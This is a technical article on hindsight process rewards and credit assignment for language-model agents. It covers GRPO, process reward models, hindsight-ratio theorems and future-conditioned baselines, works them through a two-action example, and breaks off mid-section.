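# Hindsight process rewards for scoring actions after the outcome is known

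## Step scores and what the scorer is allowed to see

A hindsight process reward is a score for a single step in an agent's attempt at a task. The scorer computes it after the attempt ends, using information the agent lacked when it took the step, such as the final result, the later steps or the correct answer. Researchers now use these scores mainly to train language-model agents, which work through a task over many turns by calling tools, opening web pages or editing code. These tasks often give only one reward, at the end, and knowing whether the agent solved the task tells us little about which of its many steps mattered.

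Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, call this difficulty the credit assignment problem. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces it to Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to divide the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it.

### The basic quantities

At each step t the agent is in a state sₜ, takes an action aₜ, may receive a reward rₜ, and moves to a new state. For a language-model agent the state is roughly the task plus everything in the conversation so far (roughly, because part of the environment stays hidden, for instance a file that the agent has not opened). An action is usually one complete reply, or one line of reasoning in a mathematical solution. The policy, written π(a|s), is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s.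 Here the policy is the language model itself, and training changes it by adjusting the model's parameters, θ. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt:

τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …)

The reward-to-go from step t is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end:

Gₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + rₜ₊₂ + …

Many papers shrink distant rewards by a discount factor, which the formulas here leave out. Reward-to-go describes one attempt, luck included. Averaging it over all the ways in which the attempt could continue under the current policy gives the value of a state, V, and fixing the first action as well gives Q:

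V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

The advantage is the difference between them, that is, how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A policy-gradient method uses these quantities to decide how to change θ. Its update has the form

g = E[ Σₜ Ψₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

where ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) is the direction in which to move the parameters so that the action becomes more likely, and Ψₜ is a weight. A positive weight makes the action more common and a negative weight makes it rarer. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, list several choices of Ψₜ that all aim at the same average update. They include the total reward of the trajectory, the reward-to-go, the reward-to-go minus a baseline b(sₜ), and the advantage. The choices differ in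 noise. A baseline is a number subtracted from the reward-to-go to reduce that noise, and V(sₜ) is the usual candidate. The advantage gives almost the lowest noise of all, but in practice nobody knows its exact value, and an algorithm has to estimate it.

### An example with two actions

Suppose that in some state the policy picks action a or action b with probability 0.5 each. A success is worth 1 and a failure 0. Success follows a with probability 0.8 and b with probability 0.2. Each action leads to its own next state, and the values of those two states are therefore 0.8 and 0.2. The value of the first state is the average of the two, V = 0.5, so a has an advantage of +0.3 and b of −0.3. Four things can happen:

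| Action and result | Share of attempts | Reward | Reward minus V | Advantage of the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, success | 0.4 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| a, failure | 0.1 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| b, success | 0.1 | 1 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| b, failure | 0.4 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.3 |

The two middle rows cover the fifth of all attempts in which the better action fails or the worse one succeeds. In these cases, the reward favors the worse action.

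To see how much this matters, suppose a single parameter θ controls the choice, with π(a) = 1/(1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0, the gradient of log π is +0.5 for a and −0.5 for b. Weighting by the plain reward gives an average update of 0.15 towards a, with a variance of about 0.10. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average at 0.15 and cuts the variance to 0.04. With the true advantage as the weight, every attempt gives an update of exactly 0.15, so the variance is zero. All three weights give the same average update, but the policy needs more attempts to learn with the first two.

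### One number for the whole attempt

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is the method that most of the work on hindsight scores for language-model agents sets out to improve. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report on a mathematical language model, introduced it in order to avoid training a separate value model, which is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same question (64 in the *DeepSeekMath* training run) and takes the group's average reward as the baseline. If attempt i earns reward Rᵢ, then every token in it receives the same advantage:

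Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If ten attempts at the two-action task fall exactly in the proportions of the table, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success gets an advantage of +1 and each failure gets −1. The one attempt that took b and succeeded by luck gets the same +1 as the four that took a and succeeded. If that attempt had thirty other steps, each of them would also get +1. When every attempt in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero, as *VeriGate* (2026) points out, and the group provides no signal. In this task, that would happen in one out of eight groups of four attempts.

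Uniform credit of this kind is mathematically valid. When the only reward comes at the end, the reward-to-go is the same from every step, so GRPO's weight (apart from its rescaling by the group) is an ordinary policy-gradient weight whose errors cancel out, but only over many attempts. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, contrasts a single mathematical solution of some 500 to 30,000 tokens with agent trajectories of 10 to 100 turns or more, which routinely run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If a wrong tool call at turn 3 makes such an attempt fail, dozens of correct actions after it get the same penalty. Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly a hundred times lower for a hundred turns. The estimate comes from a scaling argument about variance, not a measurement, but few would dispute that the ratio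 falls. *GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a successful attempt can also contain redundant or mistaken steps. GRPO reinforces those steps too, which matters as much for training as penalizing correct ones.

### What a process reward model adds

A process reward model scores each step of an attempt, while an outcome reward model scores only the result. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) built a well-known early process reward model at OpenAI, described in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They had people label the steps of model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral. They collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions and trained a model to predict the labels.

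Lightman and colleagues tested the process reward model by sampling many solutions per problem, having the model pick one, and checking its final answer. The picks were correct on 78.2% of a representative subset of the test problems, a better result than the outcome reward model's. The two models had learned from different data, so the comparison is loose. A smaller experiment that trained both kinds of model on identical solutions also favoured the process reward model, although there the large process reward model stood in for the human labellers. They did not train the solution-writing model with these scores, so their result applies to choosing among finished solutions and doesn't show how step scores work as a training signal.

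Their supervision stopped at the first wrong step. They noted that step labels therefore add nothing to the outcome label when a solution is correct, since both mean that every step is fine. For an incorrect solution, step labels add the location of the first mistake, which GRPO's single number does not include.

Not all process reward models measure the same thing, however. Some judge whether a step is correct in itself. Others estimate the probability that an attempt will end in success from this point on. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, take the second approach and define the score of step t as

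qₜ = Pr(final answer correct | problem, steps 1 to t)

When success is worth 1 and failure 0, this is the value of the state the step leads to. In the two-action example, the score would be 0.8 after a and 0.2 after b, and subtracting V = 0.5 gives back the advantages. A step can be correct without changing the chance of success, as with a true but useless line of algebra.

Training labels for qₜ come from sampling. A model continues the solution from step t several times, a program compares the final answers with the correct one, and the label is the fraction of continuations that succeed. Li and colleagues trained on data with 16 continuations per prefix. If the true probability of success is 0.8, the fraction from 16 samples has a standard deviation of 0.1, so even these labels are fairly rough.

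### Four kinds of scorer input

A process reward model scores individual steps, but the term doesn't specify what else the scorer sees. Four arrangements are common enough to describe separately.

A scorer may receive only the prefix, which is the task and the trajectory up to and including the step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) writes this as PRM([q, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁], xₜ), where q is the question and each x is a step. The model that Li and colleagues trained works this way, largely because a causal language model computes its output at each position from the earlier text only. It produces a prefix score, so action b gets 0.2 whether or not the attempt later succeeds.

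The scorer may instead have the prefix and a reference answer. The answer is privileged information, but it does not come from the future, because someone wrote it down before the agent began. A screenshot of the labelling interface in *Let's Verify Step by Step* shows the correct answer beside the problem, so the human labellers had information that the solution-writing model lacked. The reward model trained on their labels still scores each step from the prefix. The information a scorer receives when it scores can therefore differ from the information used to make its training labels. The labels for qₜ also depend on the correct answer and on an average over many sampled futures, but the scorer receives none of those futures when it is in use.

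In other designs, the scorer is given the outcome of the attempt. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) introduces HCAPO, which adds the outcome to the agent's prompt and has the same model re-score the actions it took. In *RELACE*, Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026) use a frozen copy of the policy to score each action twice, once in its original context and once with the attempt's final observation added, and compare the two scores. These designs use the outcome only to compute credit during training, and the agent never has it while acting.

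Lastly, a scorer may receive all the later steps. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains models that read the problem and the entire solution before labeling each step correct or incorrect. A contradiction in the ninth step can therefore affect the verdict on the second. The outcome doesn't have to be supplied separately, since the solution includes the final answer. This kind of scorer has the same name as the model of Li and colleagues, but it produces a hindsight score, while theirs produces a prefix score.

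*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) also uses the word "hindsight", but for a method that relabels the goal of an attempt with whatever the attempt achieved. A hindsight score keeps the goal and re-judges the step.

### Adding up the future and conditioning on it

Using later information does not by itself distinguish hindsight scores, because ordinary policy gradients use it too. The reward-to-go consists entirely of rewards that come after the action, and GRPO cannot weight any step until the attempt is over. Even when each step is scored from its prefix alone, training can bring in later information. In the process-supervised version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and all later steps.

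The two differ in the role the information plays. In the ordinary update, each future is a random sample of what tends to follow an action. With V = 0.5 as the baseline, action b gets a weight of +0.5 when it succeeds, which has the wrong sign, and −0.5 when it fails. Since b succeeds a fifth of the time, the average weight is 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.3, which is the true advantage, obtained without anyone having to judge b.

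Schulman and colleagues give a sufficient condition for the weights to produce the correct policy gradient on average. Each weight is an estimate of Q minus a baseline. The estimate may depend on anything that happens from the step onwards, provided that its average for a given state and action equals Q. The baseline may depend only on what came before the action. Using the attempt's own final reward as the baseline in the two-action task breaks this restriction and makes every weight zero.

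A hindsight scorer judges action b with access to what happened afterwards, including whether the attempt succeeded, so its scores need not average to Q or to anything else with a known relation to the advantage. Some hindsight methods do have a proof of such a relation. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019), which much of the later work builds on, gives a theorem that supports weighting each later reward by the hindsight ratio. This ratio is the probability of the action given the state the agent later reached, divided by the policy's original probability of that action. No such theorem covers a language model that reads a finished transcript and scores its steps, and its scores are open to information leakage, in which the future distorts the score. Hindsight scores also don't automatically have the guarantees of potential-based reward shaping, which adds to the reward the change in a number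 assigned to each state.

A value function avoids the problem by averaging over possible futures beforehand. Pignatelli and colleagues describe values as turning a signal that depends on the future into one that depends only on the present. But V or Q must be estimated well for states that the agent may visit only once, which takes a lot of computation for long trajectories. Much of the appeal of a hindsight score is that it extracts step-level credit from the one future that occurred.

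## How a known outcome is turned into credit for an action

Suppose an observer knows that an attempt at the two-action task succeeded, but not which action the agent took. The policy picks a and b equally often, but four out of five successes follow a, so the probability that the agent took a is 0.8. Knowing about the success raises this probability from 0.5 because a leads to success more often than b does. *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, by Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues at DeepMind, uses this relationship to rewrite Q, V and the advantage in terms of the probability of each action given what happened later.

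### The hindsight ratio

Take a state s, a policy π and some fact f about the rest of the attempt, such as a state that the agent reached later, the reward-to-go or plain success. The hindsight distribution h is the probability that the agent took action a in s, given f:

h(a|s, f) = P(aₜ = a | sₜ = s, f)

The probability refers to all the attempts that the policy could make from s. In any single attempt the action is on record, so h describes how common the action is among attempts that share the outcome. Bayes' rule gives

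h(a|s, f) = π(a|s) · P(f|s, a) / P(f|s)

and dividing by π(a|s) gives the hindsight ratio:

h(a|s, f) / π(a|s) = P(f|s, a) / P(f|s)

The right-hand side is the factor by which the action changed the probability of the outcome, compared with letting the policy choose. A ratio above 1 means the action made the outcome more likely, and a ratio of 1 means it made no difference. In the two-action task, success has probability 0.5 overall, 0.8 after a and 0.2 after b. The ratios are therefore 1.6 for a and 0.4 for b given success, and 0.4 for a and 1.6 for b given failure.

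When success is worth 1 and failure 0, the probability of success after an action is Q and the overall probability is V. The ratio for success is then Q/V, and

V(s) · (h/π − 1) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = A(s, a)

The equation gives 0.5 × 0.6 = +0.3 for a and 0.5 × (−0.6) = −0.3 for b, which are the true advantages. It also gives Q from V and the exact ratio, so conditioning on success is another way to compute Q, and it helps only if h is easier to estimate than Q.

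Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, studies h given success as a policy. A model would learn this policy by perfectly imitating the actions in its own successful attempts, a common way to train language models. Russo proves that this imitation never lowers the success rate. In a one-step task, the relative gain equals the average of (A/V)² over the policy's actions. Here A/V is ±0.6, so the success rate rises by 36%, from 0.5 to 0.68. Russo's own example has two actions with success rates of 0.495 and 0.505, which give ratios of 0.99 and 1.01. Imitation then raises the success rate from 0.5 to only 0.50005, because the outcome contains very little information about the action when the choice of action hardly affects success.

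### Crediting rewards through later states

Theorem 1 of *Hindsight Credit Assignment* uses the states that the agent reaches later. Without discounting, it reads

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ Σₖ (hₖ(a|s, sₜ₊ₖ) / π(a|s)) · rₜ₊ₖ ]

where k runs over the later steps and hₖ is the probability of a given the state k steps on. The average covers attempts that start in s and follow the policy from the first action, whichever action that turns out to be. The proof is short. Q is the immediate reward plus, for every later state y, the probability of reaching y after a times the average reward there. Bayes' rule replaces the probability of reaching y after a with the probability of reaching y at all, multiplied by the hindsight ratio.

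The theorem requires that the policy sometimes takes a, and that the average reward in y does not depend on which action led there. The second condition is the Markov property, and hidden information can break it. Suppose an agent corrupts a file at step 3, but its screen at step 10 looks the same as it would if the file were intact. If the scorer conditions on the screen, the ratio for the damaging action is 1, and the later loss of reward does not count against that action.

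If both actions in the two-action task can eventually lead to a shared success state, where the agent collects its reward, each success adds 1.6 to the estimate for a and 0.4 to the estimate for b. Half of all attempts succeed, so the averages are 0.8 and 0.2, the correct values of Q. Even a success after b counts more towards a than towards b, whereas an ordinary policy gradient would have made b more likely after that attempt. The average policy update is still 0.15, with a variance of about 0.02, compared with 0.04 when the update uses the reward minus V.

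This advantage disappears when the later state records the action. If a language-model agent's state is its whole conversation, every later state includes the reply the agent gave, so h is 1 for that reply and 0 for all others. The theorem still holds, but it reduces to dividing the reward by the probability of the action taken, and an attempt no longer gives any information about the alternatives.

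### Crediting the action from the return

A scorer can also condition on the reward-to-go G alone. Theorem 2 states that for an action a

V(s) = E[ G · π(a|s) / h(a|s, G) | s, a ]

where the average now covers only attempts that begin with a. Subtracting this from Q gives the advantage:

A(s, a) = E[ (1 − π(a|s) / h(a|s, G)) · G | s, a ]

The ratio is upside down here because the formula starts from attempts that took a and corrects them to represent the policy as a whole. In the two-action task it produces these weights:

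| Action and result | Share of attempts | h for the action taken | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, success | 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.375 |
| a, failure | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| b, success | 0.1 | 0.2 | −1.5 |
| b, failure | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |

Action a succeeds 80% of the time, so its average weight is 0.8 × 0.375 = +0.3. Action b succeeds 20% of the time and averages 0.2 × (−1.5) = −0.3. Both averages match the true advantages.

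Action b is penalized only when it succeeds, because a failure has a reward of 0 and multiplying by 0 gives no penalty. A fifth of b's attempts succeed, so those successes have to account for its whole disadvantage of −0.3, and each one receives −0.3 / 0.2 = −1.5. A success after b is also evidence against b, because b is rarer among successes than in the policy.

The individual scores depend on where the reward scale starts. If success were worth 0 and failure −1, only failures would receive credit, with +1.5 for a failure after a and −0.375 for a failure after b. The average scores for a and b would still be +0.3 and −0.3. Even when the formula is exact, a single return-conditioned score is therefore a poor measure of the step in that attempt, because only the average over attempts stays the same when the scale's starting point changes.

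Proposition 1 concerns whether the weight above biases the policy gradient. The weight is G minus a baseline, (π/h) · G, which depends on the result of the attempt. The gradient stays unbiased because, by Theorem 2, this baseline averages V(s) after every action. In the example, it averages 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 after a and 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 after b. Schulman and colleagues' condition, that a baseline depend only on what came before the action, is therefore sufficient but not necessary. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) develops other baselines that use the future.

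An unbiased method can still be noisy. Harutyunyan and colleagues expected their baseline to remove much of the noise because the baseline is proportional to the return. In the two-action task, however, the resulting update has a variance of about 0.048, slightly higher than the 0.04 from subtracting V. Most of that variance comes from the rare weight of −1.5.

Theorem 2 also needs a stronger condition than Theorem 1: every return that the policy can obtain from s must be possible after a. If b is replaced with an action c that always fails, V falls to 0.4 and c has a true advantage of −0.4. But every attempt with c has a return of 0 and therefore a weight of 0, so c is never penalized. The average update towards a is 0.1, half the correct size. Language-model agents often have actions like c, such as deleting a file that the task requires. An appendix to *Hindsight Credit Assignment* gives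 another return-conditioned formula, which averages G · h/π over attempts with any first action. It needs only π(a|s) > 0 and correctly gives c a Q of 0.

### The need for an accurate hindsight distribution

All of these results assume the exact h. In practice, researchers approximate h by training an ordinary classifier to predict the action from the state and the outcome. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* argues that this should be easier than modeling the environment, because there are usually far fewer actions than states. The argument is weaker for a language-model agent, because any reply it can write is a possible action.

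Errors in h bias the credit. Suppose the model estimates that 60% of successes followed a and 40% followed b, instead of 80% and 20%. The return-conditioned credits then average +0.13 and −0.05. A model that reproduces the policy makes every weight zero. Underestimating a small probability is worse, because h is in the denominator. If the model gives b a probability of 0.05 among successes, each success after b gets a credit of −9, and b's average credit is −1.8, six times the correct value.

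The correct h also changes during training, because it depends on the policy as well as the environment. Suppose the policy has improved and now picks a 80% of the time, but the model of h still reflects the old policy. It estimates that 80% of successes follow a, which now equals the policy's own probability. Every ratio is therefore 1 and learning stops, although the true advantages are +0.12 and −0.48. In the master's thesis *Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, Schubert (2022) identified this lag as the main weakness of the state-conditioned method. With a perfect h, the method clearly beat the ordinary baseline on every task in the thesis. This supports the theorem, but a perfect h can be calculated only in simple environments.

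Velu, Vaidyanath and Arumugam (2023) ran into the problem with division in *Hindsight-DICE*. When they estimated h directly, π/h varied greatly during training, which made learning unstable. Limiting π/h to between 0 and 1 steadied the training, but the agents still ended with suboptimal policies. In the two-action task, that limit keeps 1 − π/h from ever being negative, so a lucky success after b gets 0 instead of −1.5. This removes the correction that makes the method unbiased, which may be one reason the policies were suboptimal. Velu and colleagues proposed estimating the ratio through a separate optimization problem, which also requires a learned model of the returns.

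### Exact ratios from ordinary values

GraphHCA, which Zhu and colleagues published in September 2026, avoids estimating h. It applies to tasks where the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and where taking a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state. Its exact result also assumes that the chance of success depends only on the current state, not on the history or the step number.

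Let Φ(s) be the probability that the current policy succeeds from s. With this reward, Φ is the same as V. If action a always leads from s to s′, then the probability of success after a is Φ(s′), and the hindsight ratio becomes

h(a|s, success) / π(a|s) = Φ(s′) / Φ(s)

In the two-action task the ratios are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, as before. (The remaining uncertainty must now come from the agent's own later choices, because the environment has no randomness.)

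The right-hand side does not depend on how this particular attempt ended. A process reward model that estimates the probability of success from each prefix supplies both numbers. If its scores are accurate, dividing each prefix score by the previous one gives the exact hindsight credit, so for these tasks a scorer that reads the outcome cannot do better. Its only possible advantage is that it may be cheaper or easier to train.

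Russo notes that writing a mathematical solution fits the assumption of fixed transitions, because each new token is appended to the text. The assumption fails for a search engine whose results change. The assumption about the step number can also fail when a task limits the number of steps, as many agent tasks do, because the same web page offers a better chance of success with forty steps left than with two.

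### The logarithm of the ratio

Zhu and colleagues use the logarithm of the ratio as the step's credit:

ℓ(s, a) = log Φ(s′) − log Φ(s)

Because each credit is a difference in log Φ, the intermediate terms cancel when the credits of an attempt are added, leaving the final log Φ minus the initial one. In the two-action task, every successful attempt has a total credit of log 1 − log 0.5 = 0.69, but the split between steps depends on the first action. If it is a, the first step gets 0.47 and the rest of the attempt gets 0.22. If it is b, the first step gets −0.92 and the later steps, which made up for it, get 1.61. GRPO gives every step the same credit in both cases.

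The logarithm changes the scale, however. Advantages average to zero over the policy's actions, whereas the log credits obey

E[ ℓ(s, a) ] = −KL(π ‖ h)

where the average is over actions drawn from the policy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. The average log credit is therefore negative wherever the choice of action affects the chance of success. With log ratios of +0.47 and −0.92, it is −0.22 in the two-action task. A shift that is the same for every action in a state does no harm to the policy gradient. The uneven spacing remains, though: two advantages of equal size, +0.3 and −0.3, have become credits of which one is twice as large as the other.

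The negative sign comes from fixing the outcome at success. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) averages the log ratio over the returns that actually follow each action, including failures. This average is the mutual information between the current step and the return, given the earlier steps. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is never negative. In the two-action task it is 0.19. The two identities do not conflict, but the average log ratio has no meaning unless one specifies which outcomes it includes.

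### Why fixed transitions matter

Suppose an agent in a state with Φ = 0.5 can choose between a safe action and a gamble. The safe action leads to a state with a success probability of 0.5. The gamble leads to a state where that probability is 0.9 half the time and to one where it is 0.1 the other half. Both actions succeed half the time, so both have a true hindsight ratio of 1 and an advantage of 0.

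The ratio Φ(s′)/Φ(s) is still correct on average, since after the gamble it is 1.8 or 0.2, with a mean of 1. Taking the logarithm biases the credit against the gamble. The mean of log 0.9 and log 0.1 is −1.20, while log 0.5 is −0.69, so the gamble receives 0.51 less credit on average than the safe action. This is the same average credit as for an action that always leads to a state with a 0.3 probability of success. Training on these credits would therefore favor a safe action that succeeds 40% of the time over a gamble that succeeds 50% of the time. Averaging Φ over the possible next states before taking the logarithm would correct this, but it requires several observations of the same action in the same state.

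Individual scores also depend on luck. The gamble scores log 1.8 = +0.59 when the agent is lucky and log 0.2 = −1.61 when it isn't, although the decision was the same. Russo describes a related effect in imitation: choosing successful attempts selects for luck in the environment as well as good actions, but a policy that imitates those attempts can reproduce only the actions. This effect disappears in deterministic environments.

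Even in a deterministic task, the credits that GraphHCA uses in training differ from the exact ratio. Zhu and colleagues estimate Φ from a group of eight attempts by merging identical states, and they multiply it by 0.95 per step so that detours reduce the credit. If a state never led to success, Φ is 0 and its logarithm is infinite, so they replace values below 0.01 with 0.01. The raw penalty for a fatal mistake therefore depends on this floor. They also standardize the credits of all transitions that leave the same state, which removes the negative average but also discards the size of the effect. For two equally common actions, success probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 give standardized credits of +1 and −1, and so do probabilities of 0.505 and 0.495. A state that the agents visited only once gets no step credit, which severely limits the method in tasks where each conversation is different.

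### Credit under the current policy

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) argue in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* that existing methods, including hindsight reweighting, often fail to separate skill from luck. In their SkillLuck example, an agent acts at random, and its first action selects one of two branches. On the skill branch, one final action always succeeds and the other always fails. On the luck branch, success has probability 0.5 whatever the agent does. They want the first action to earn more credit when it leads to a success on the skill branch than on the luck branch, and they report that only their method achieves this.

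They object more to the quantity being estimated than to how it is calculated. A random agent succeeds half of the time on either branch, so either first action has an advantage of 0 and a hindsight ratio of 1. That is the correct credit for improving the current policy by a small step. Li, Lee and Bareinboim also report that only the advantage and their own method give zero credit to the last action on the luck branch. An exact return-conditioned h would also give zero there, because both last actions are equally common among the successes. The hindsight method's failure to do so in their report is therefore probably due to a different variant of the method or an imperfect estimate.

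Until the agent has learned the right last action, even a perfect hindsight ratio gives it no reason to prefer the skill branch when choosing its first action. Once it has learned that action, the skill branch always succeeds and the overall success rate is 0.75, so the ratio is 1/0.75 = 1.33 for choosing the skill branch and 0.67 for choosing the luck branch.

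## When knowledge of the future biases the score

The rest of a trajectory can reveal to a scorer which action the agent took, how chance events turned out and what the correct answer was, all information the agent didn't have while deciding. Seeing the action can cancel the credit it deserves or turn that credit into noise. Seeing the chance outcomes or the answer can make a careful action look like wasted effort.

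### Separating luck from skill

Some knowledge of the future improves a score. In *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Mesnard and colleagues at DeepMind describe Alice, who joins a soccer game with strangers. She plays badly, but her team wins because her teammate Megan is very good. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, an ordinary policy gradient reinforces everything Alice did. Subtracting V doesn't solve this, because before the game Alice could only assume that Megan was average and that the team had a 50% chance of winning, which makes V 0. After the game, a baseline can include Megan's skill, which brings it close to 1, so the win earns Alice almost no credit. This correction is valid because nothing Alice did affected how good Megan is.

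The two-action task shows the arithmetic. Suppose each attempt has a hidden difficulty, which the environment draws before the agent acts:

| Difficulty | Share of attempts | Result of a | Result of b | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.2 | success | success | 1 |
| Medium | 0.6 | success | failure | 0.5 |
| Hard | 0.2 | failure | failure | 0 |

Action a still succeeds 80% of the time and b 20%. If the difficulty becomes visible after the attempt, the average reward at that difficulty can serve as the baseline. Easy and hard attempts, which include all of b's lucky successes, then get a weight of 0. Medium attempts get a weight of +0.5 for a and −0.5 for b. Averaged over all attempts, the weights are 0.6 × 0.5 = +0.3 for a and −0.3 for b, which are the true advantages. The variance of the policy update falls from 0.04 with V as the baseline to 0.015.

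Theorem 2 of Mesnard and colleagues generalizes this. Let Φ be any summary of the trajectory, and let V(s, Φ) be the average reward-to-go from s among attempts with that summary. If Φ is independent of the action given the state, the weight

Gₜ − V(sₜ, Φ)

gives the correct policy gradient on average, and

E[ (Gₜ − V(sₜ, Φ))² ] ≤ E[ (Gₜ − V(sₜ))² ]

In the example, the two sides of the inequality are 0.15 and 0.25. The inequality holds because V(s, Φ) predicts the reward-to-go from more information than V(s) does. The gradient stays correct on average if Φ contains no information about the action. Among attempts with the same Φ, the actions then still occur with the policy's probabilities, so ∇ log π averages to zero and subtracting any function of Φ doesn't change the average gradient.

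### Baselines that contain the action

If Φ does reveal the action, V(s, Φ) equals Q(s, a), so the baseline is 0.8 after a and 0.2 after b. The average weight is then zero for both actions, and the agent learns nothing. Mesnard and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, because the agent attributes the whole outcome to chance. *Hindsight Value Function for Variance Reduction in Stochastic Dynamic Environment* (2021) describes the extreme case, in which the baseline equals the return. *Value-driven Hindsight Modelling* (2020) therefore rules out using its hindsight value as a baseline. It uses that value to find which features of the future predict the return, then trains a model to predict those features from the present state.

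A partial leak shrinks the weights. If Φ reports the action correctly 75% of the time, the average weights in the two-action task are ±0.225 instead of ±0.3. If it is correct 90% of the time, they fall to ±0.108. The signs stay correct, but training would be slow on the decisions that leave the clearest traces in the rest of the trajectory.

Theorem 1 of Mesnard and colleagues gives a correction for summaries that depend on the action. The weight becomes

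Gₜ − (π(aₜ|sₜ) / P(aₜ|sₜ, Φ)) · V(sₜ, Φ)

P is the hindsight distribution conditioned on Φ, so the factor in front of V is the reciprocal of the hindsight ratio. When Φ is independent of the action, the factor is 1 and the formula reduces to Theorem 2's. When Φ is the return, V(s, Φ) equals G and the formula becomes the return-conditioned one from *Hindsight Credit Assignment*. As in that paper, small probabilities in the denominator can add noise.

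Like the return-conditioned formula, the correction can be biased if Φ rules out an action the policy might have taken. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023) give a simple case in *Would I have gotten that reward?*. One arm of a slot machine pays 1 and the other −2, and the policy picks them with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The value is 0, so the true advantages are 1 and −2. But each payment reveals which arm the agent pulled, so h is 1, and the return-conditioned formula gives 1/3 and −4/3.

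Those credits at least have the right signs. If the two arms gave rewards of 1 and 0.5, the same formula would stop the agent from ever settling on the better arm. It multiplies each reward by 1 − π, so once the policy picks the better arm two thirds of the time, both arms get a weight of 1/3 and learning stops.

The practical difficulty is finding a summary that is independent of the action. Sometimes a researcher can choose one by hand. In StarCraft II, for example, a baseline can include the opponent's private observations at the moment of the decision. This works only if the researcher knows that the information doesn't depend on the action. Mesnard and colleagues instead train a network to produce the summary, Φ, from the whole trajectory. A second network predicts the action from the state and Φ, and the training loss penalizes the first network by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between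 the policy and that prediction. If Φ contains information about the action that the second network fails to detect, that information still biases the baseline.

Each step also needs its own summary, because a crash at step 20 may be bad luck when judging step 15 but a consequence of what the agent installed at step 3.

### Inferring luck from the outcome

Few environments record how lucky the agent was. In *Posterior Value Functions*, Nota, Thomas and Da Silva (2021) use later observations to infer the hidden parts of earlier states, then build the baseline from the resulting probabilities. In the two-action task, the hidden part is the difficulty. A success after action *a* rules out a hard attempt and leaves a 25% chance that the attempt was easy and a 75% chance that it was medium. The baseline is therefore 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625.

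| Action and result | Share of attempts | Inferred difficulty | Baseline | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, success | 0.4 | easy 25%, medium 75% | 0.625 | +0.375 |
| a, failure | 0.1 | hard | 0 | 0 |
| b, success | 0.1 | easy | 1 | 0 |
| b, failure | 0.4 | medium 75%, hard 25% | 0.375 | −0.375 |

The average weights are again +0.3 and −0.3, and the variance of the update is only about 0.006. Nota and colleagues prove that their baselines are unbiased and never increase the variance.

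The baseline depends on both the action and the result, but like the return-conditioned baseline, it averages 0.5 after either action. Averaging the inferred difficulties over all attempts that began with a gives the original split of 20%, 60% and 20%, and the same holds for b. Mesnard and colleagues prove a general version, provided that the model of the hidden factor reproduces the observed results perfectly.

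Several models can meet that condition. For example, the outcomes of a and b could be independent, with success probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Nobody could tell this model apart from the easy, medium and hard version, because each attempt shows the result of only one action. Yet a success after a would get +0.4 instead of +0.375, and a failure would get −0.1 instead of 0. The average for a is +0.3 in both versions. The data therefore determine how much credit an action deserves on average, but not how much of a particular result was luck.

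### Limiting the information, or moving it to the critic

Venuto, Lau and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradients Incorporating the Future*, take a less selective approach. During training, a network reads each trajectory backwards and passes a compressed summary of the future to the policy and the value function. A penalty keeps the distribution of this summary close to a second distribution, which is computed from the current state alone and supplies the summary when the agent acts. The penalty puts an upper bound on the mutual information between the summary and the future. Because such summaries can easily end up containing no information, Venuto and colleagues add training objectives that force them to include some information about the future.

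The bound applies to all information about the future, whether it concerns luck or the action. A tight bound can therefore discard useful information about luck, while a loose one can let in information about the action. Unlike the penalty that Mesnard and colleagues use, the bound isn't designed to enforce independence from the action, so Theorem 2 gives no guarantee for a baseline built this way.

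Whether a leaked action does harm also depends on where the score enters the update. A baseline is subtracted from the reward-to-go, whereas a critic replaces it. Mokeddem, Lambrechts and colleagues (2026), in *Future-Informed Actor-Critic*, define a critic that receives the state, the action and any feature z of the future:

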